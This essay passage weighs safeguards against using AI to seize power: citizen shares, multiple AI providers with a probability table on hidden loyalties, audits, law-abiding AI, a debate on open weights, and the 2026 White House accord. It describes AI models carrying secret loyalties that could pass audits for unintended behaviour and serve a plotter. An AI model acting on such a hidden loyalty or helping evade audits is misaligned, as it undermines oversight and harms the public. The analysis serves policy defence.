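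People who are given shares may sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash. A dividend that people can't sell avoids this problem, but the government can still reduce it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. His successor won office promising to restore the dividend in full, but the legislature mostly declined to pay that much. Alaska is a working democracy, and its politicians reduced the dividend even though they needed the recipients' votes.

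Owning shares also doesn't help if the courts can't make the state respect them. After Russia broke up the oil company Yukos, arbitrators in The Hague awarded its former majority shareholders about $50 billion in 2014, which Russia refused to pay. The shareholders could at least ask foreign courts to seize Russian property abroad, but a controlling group with a self-sufficient economy might keep nothing within those courts' reach.

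Shares and taxes could still be very valuable. They would enrich people during the transition, while AI wealth is growing and courts still work, and give millions of people a reason to defend the arrangement. But they can't replace safeguards on the machines that enforce the law.

### Safeguards on the machines themselves

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against coups in which AI is loyal to one leader, secretly loyal to someone else, or available only to a few. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. How much this helps depends on how much force each provider's machines control. If there are three providers, and each one's machines have an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one provider's machines have one and about a 0.01 per cent chance that all three do. Compared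 with relying on a single provider, using three therefore raises the risk if one provider's machines are enough for a coup, and lowers it if all three are needed.

| Compromised forces needed to seize power | Chance that there are enough |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% |
| Any one | 14% |

With a single provider the chance would be 5 per cent. Having three providers makes the country much safer if any two of the forces can stop the third, but less safe if any one of them could win alone. The loyalties might also not be independent, for example if all three developers had used the same compromised model to write their code. Having three providers also doesn't protect the country from a president whom all three forces lawfully obey.

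Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, share their best AI with several parties, and enforce rules on how people may use it. Audits have to come early, because an inspector who finds a hidden loyalty in a prototype can stop the army from buying it, but can only warn people once the system is deployed. Sharing AI with courts, legislatures and outside auditors would give them some chance of understanding what the executive's systems are doing.

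Legal limits built into the AI could still work during the seizure itself, as could rival suppliers' machines. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors argued in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, so that nobody can use them as perfectly loyal henchmen.

The weakness of law-abiding AI is that rulers can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament, after police had arrested many Communist deputies and driven others into hiding. A law-abiding AI would have had to decide whether that vote was valid. If it deferred to the official record, it would have obeyed the dictatorship. For it to judge legitimacy itself, its developers would have had to trust its judgment over that of a government with wide support.

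The owner could also retrain it. A government could reduce that danger by requiring a court, the legislature and the developer all to approve any change to the military's AI, and by building the hardware so that none of them could make a change alone. Anyone with physical access to the servers can eventually rewrite the rules the AI follows, so one commenter on the debate between Seth Herd and cousin_it suggested putting them on the Moon, where secret tampering would be very difficult. He called the idea crazy and undeveloped.

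### Whether to give everyone powerful AI

A more radical commitment is to give people AI of their own. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Nobody can recall every copy, so this commitment is harder to take back than a vote, dividend or audit. Access through a company's servers is a much weaker commitment, because the company can cut people off when they need it.

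Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether this would make people safer. cousin_it thinks a good future is much more likely with many AIs in many hands than with a few controlled by overlords. He rejects the usual objection that one person with powerful AI could threaten the whole world, because everyone else's technology improves too. If someone in a basement uses AI to design a virus, he argues, other people can use theirs to design the cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and the largest weapons are the easiest for a powerful state to detect. He expects people to use small AIs mainly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance.

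He also cites India, where famines killed millions under British rule and, he says, stopped with independence. The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press for the change, so the example is better evidence for making rulers accountable than for giving everyone the means to fight them.

Herd thinks AI stops being comparable to ordinary weapons once it can invent new weapons or build better AI. A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but this kind of AI might turn a small advantage into an overwhelming one. Defenders would then have to keep up with every new form of attack. If there were ten, and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of keeping up with each, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of keeping up with them all. The first person to strike might win everything, which favours the most ruthless.

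Herd argues that to prevent this, someone would have to watch every site where people could build weapons or train AI, which would concentrate power again and defeat the purpose of spreading it. A leading power with AI strong enough to stop attacks from all the others would pose the same problem, because it could probably use that AI to crush them.

Each shares some of the other's concern. cousin_it grants that someone in a basement might invent a device with which they could hold the world to ransom, though he thinks stronger AIs elsewhere might foresee and prevent it. Herd thinks that sharing today's open models probably makes the world safer, and he would like broad access to continue until AI threatens everyone's survival. Herd later wrote that their points were compatible: the elite shouldn't control transformative AI, and nobody should hand out AI capable of a takeover.

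Herd expects the people leading the AI race to decide when AI has become too dangerous to share. They would gain from keeping it to themselves, but if Herd is right about the weapons, someone has to make that decision. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the most capable systems with several institutions, which seems better than either giving them to everyone or restricting them to the leading developers. A legislature, a court and an opposition party with AI as good as the president's could check him without everyone having the same tools. This would work only if the president couldn't switch off their access.

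### What the rules of 2026 would do against a seizure

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and it is not a law. Each company agrees to four layers of checks, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

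- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The government appoints no common auditor, and there is no single method of testing.

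These checks mainly address AI that disobeys. The signatories want their technology to behave "as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor who looked only for unintended behaviour might pass a model secretly loyal to a chief executive, because it would behave as he intended.

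The checks could still hinder a plotter, because a chief executive would have to deceive or win over the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee, any of whom might reveal the plot. The checks would be weaker at a company where the chief executive can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls most of the votes. The accord's four layers also don't cover the government's own use of AI, which is a serious gap if heads of government are the people most likely to seize power, as the Forethought essay's estimates suggest.

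Illinois's audit law is a stronger commitment, because a company that skips a legally required audit can face penalties. The threat of penalties gives executives a reason to comply if they expect to remain in business and answerable to courts, but it would matter little to someone who expected to control the courts within a year. Congress could also override a state law before anyone tried to seize power, and a state has few ways to inspect the federal government's military AI.

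Outside evaluators with permanent access may be more useful for giving warning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the pledge. Evaluators who saw the most capable models before release could tell others how far ahead a company was, or that its leaders were using a system nobody else knew about. A coalition needs this information to form in time. But the companies made the pledge voluntarily and can limit what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment in October. The arrangement would protect the public much better if evaluators could report to a legislature or a court without the company's permission.

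Since then, policy has moved more towards coordination than restraint. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. The scheme does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and it gives nobody outside the executive branch a way to check what officials do with what they learn.

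According to The Western Journal, the accord's signatories accept that lawmakers might one day make its four layers compulsory. Lawmakers would find this easiest while the companies still depend on governments for permits, contracts and protection, and while governments still depend on voters and soldiers.
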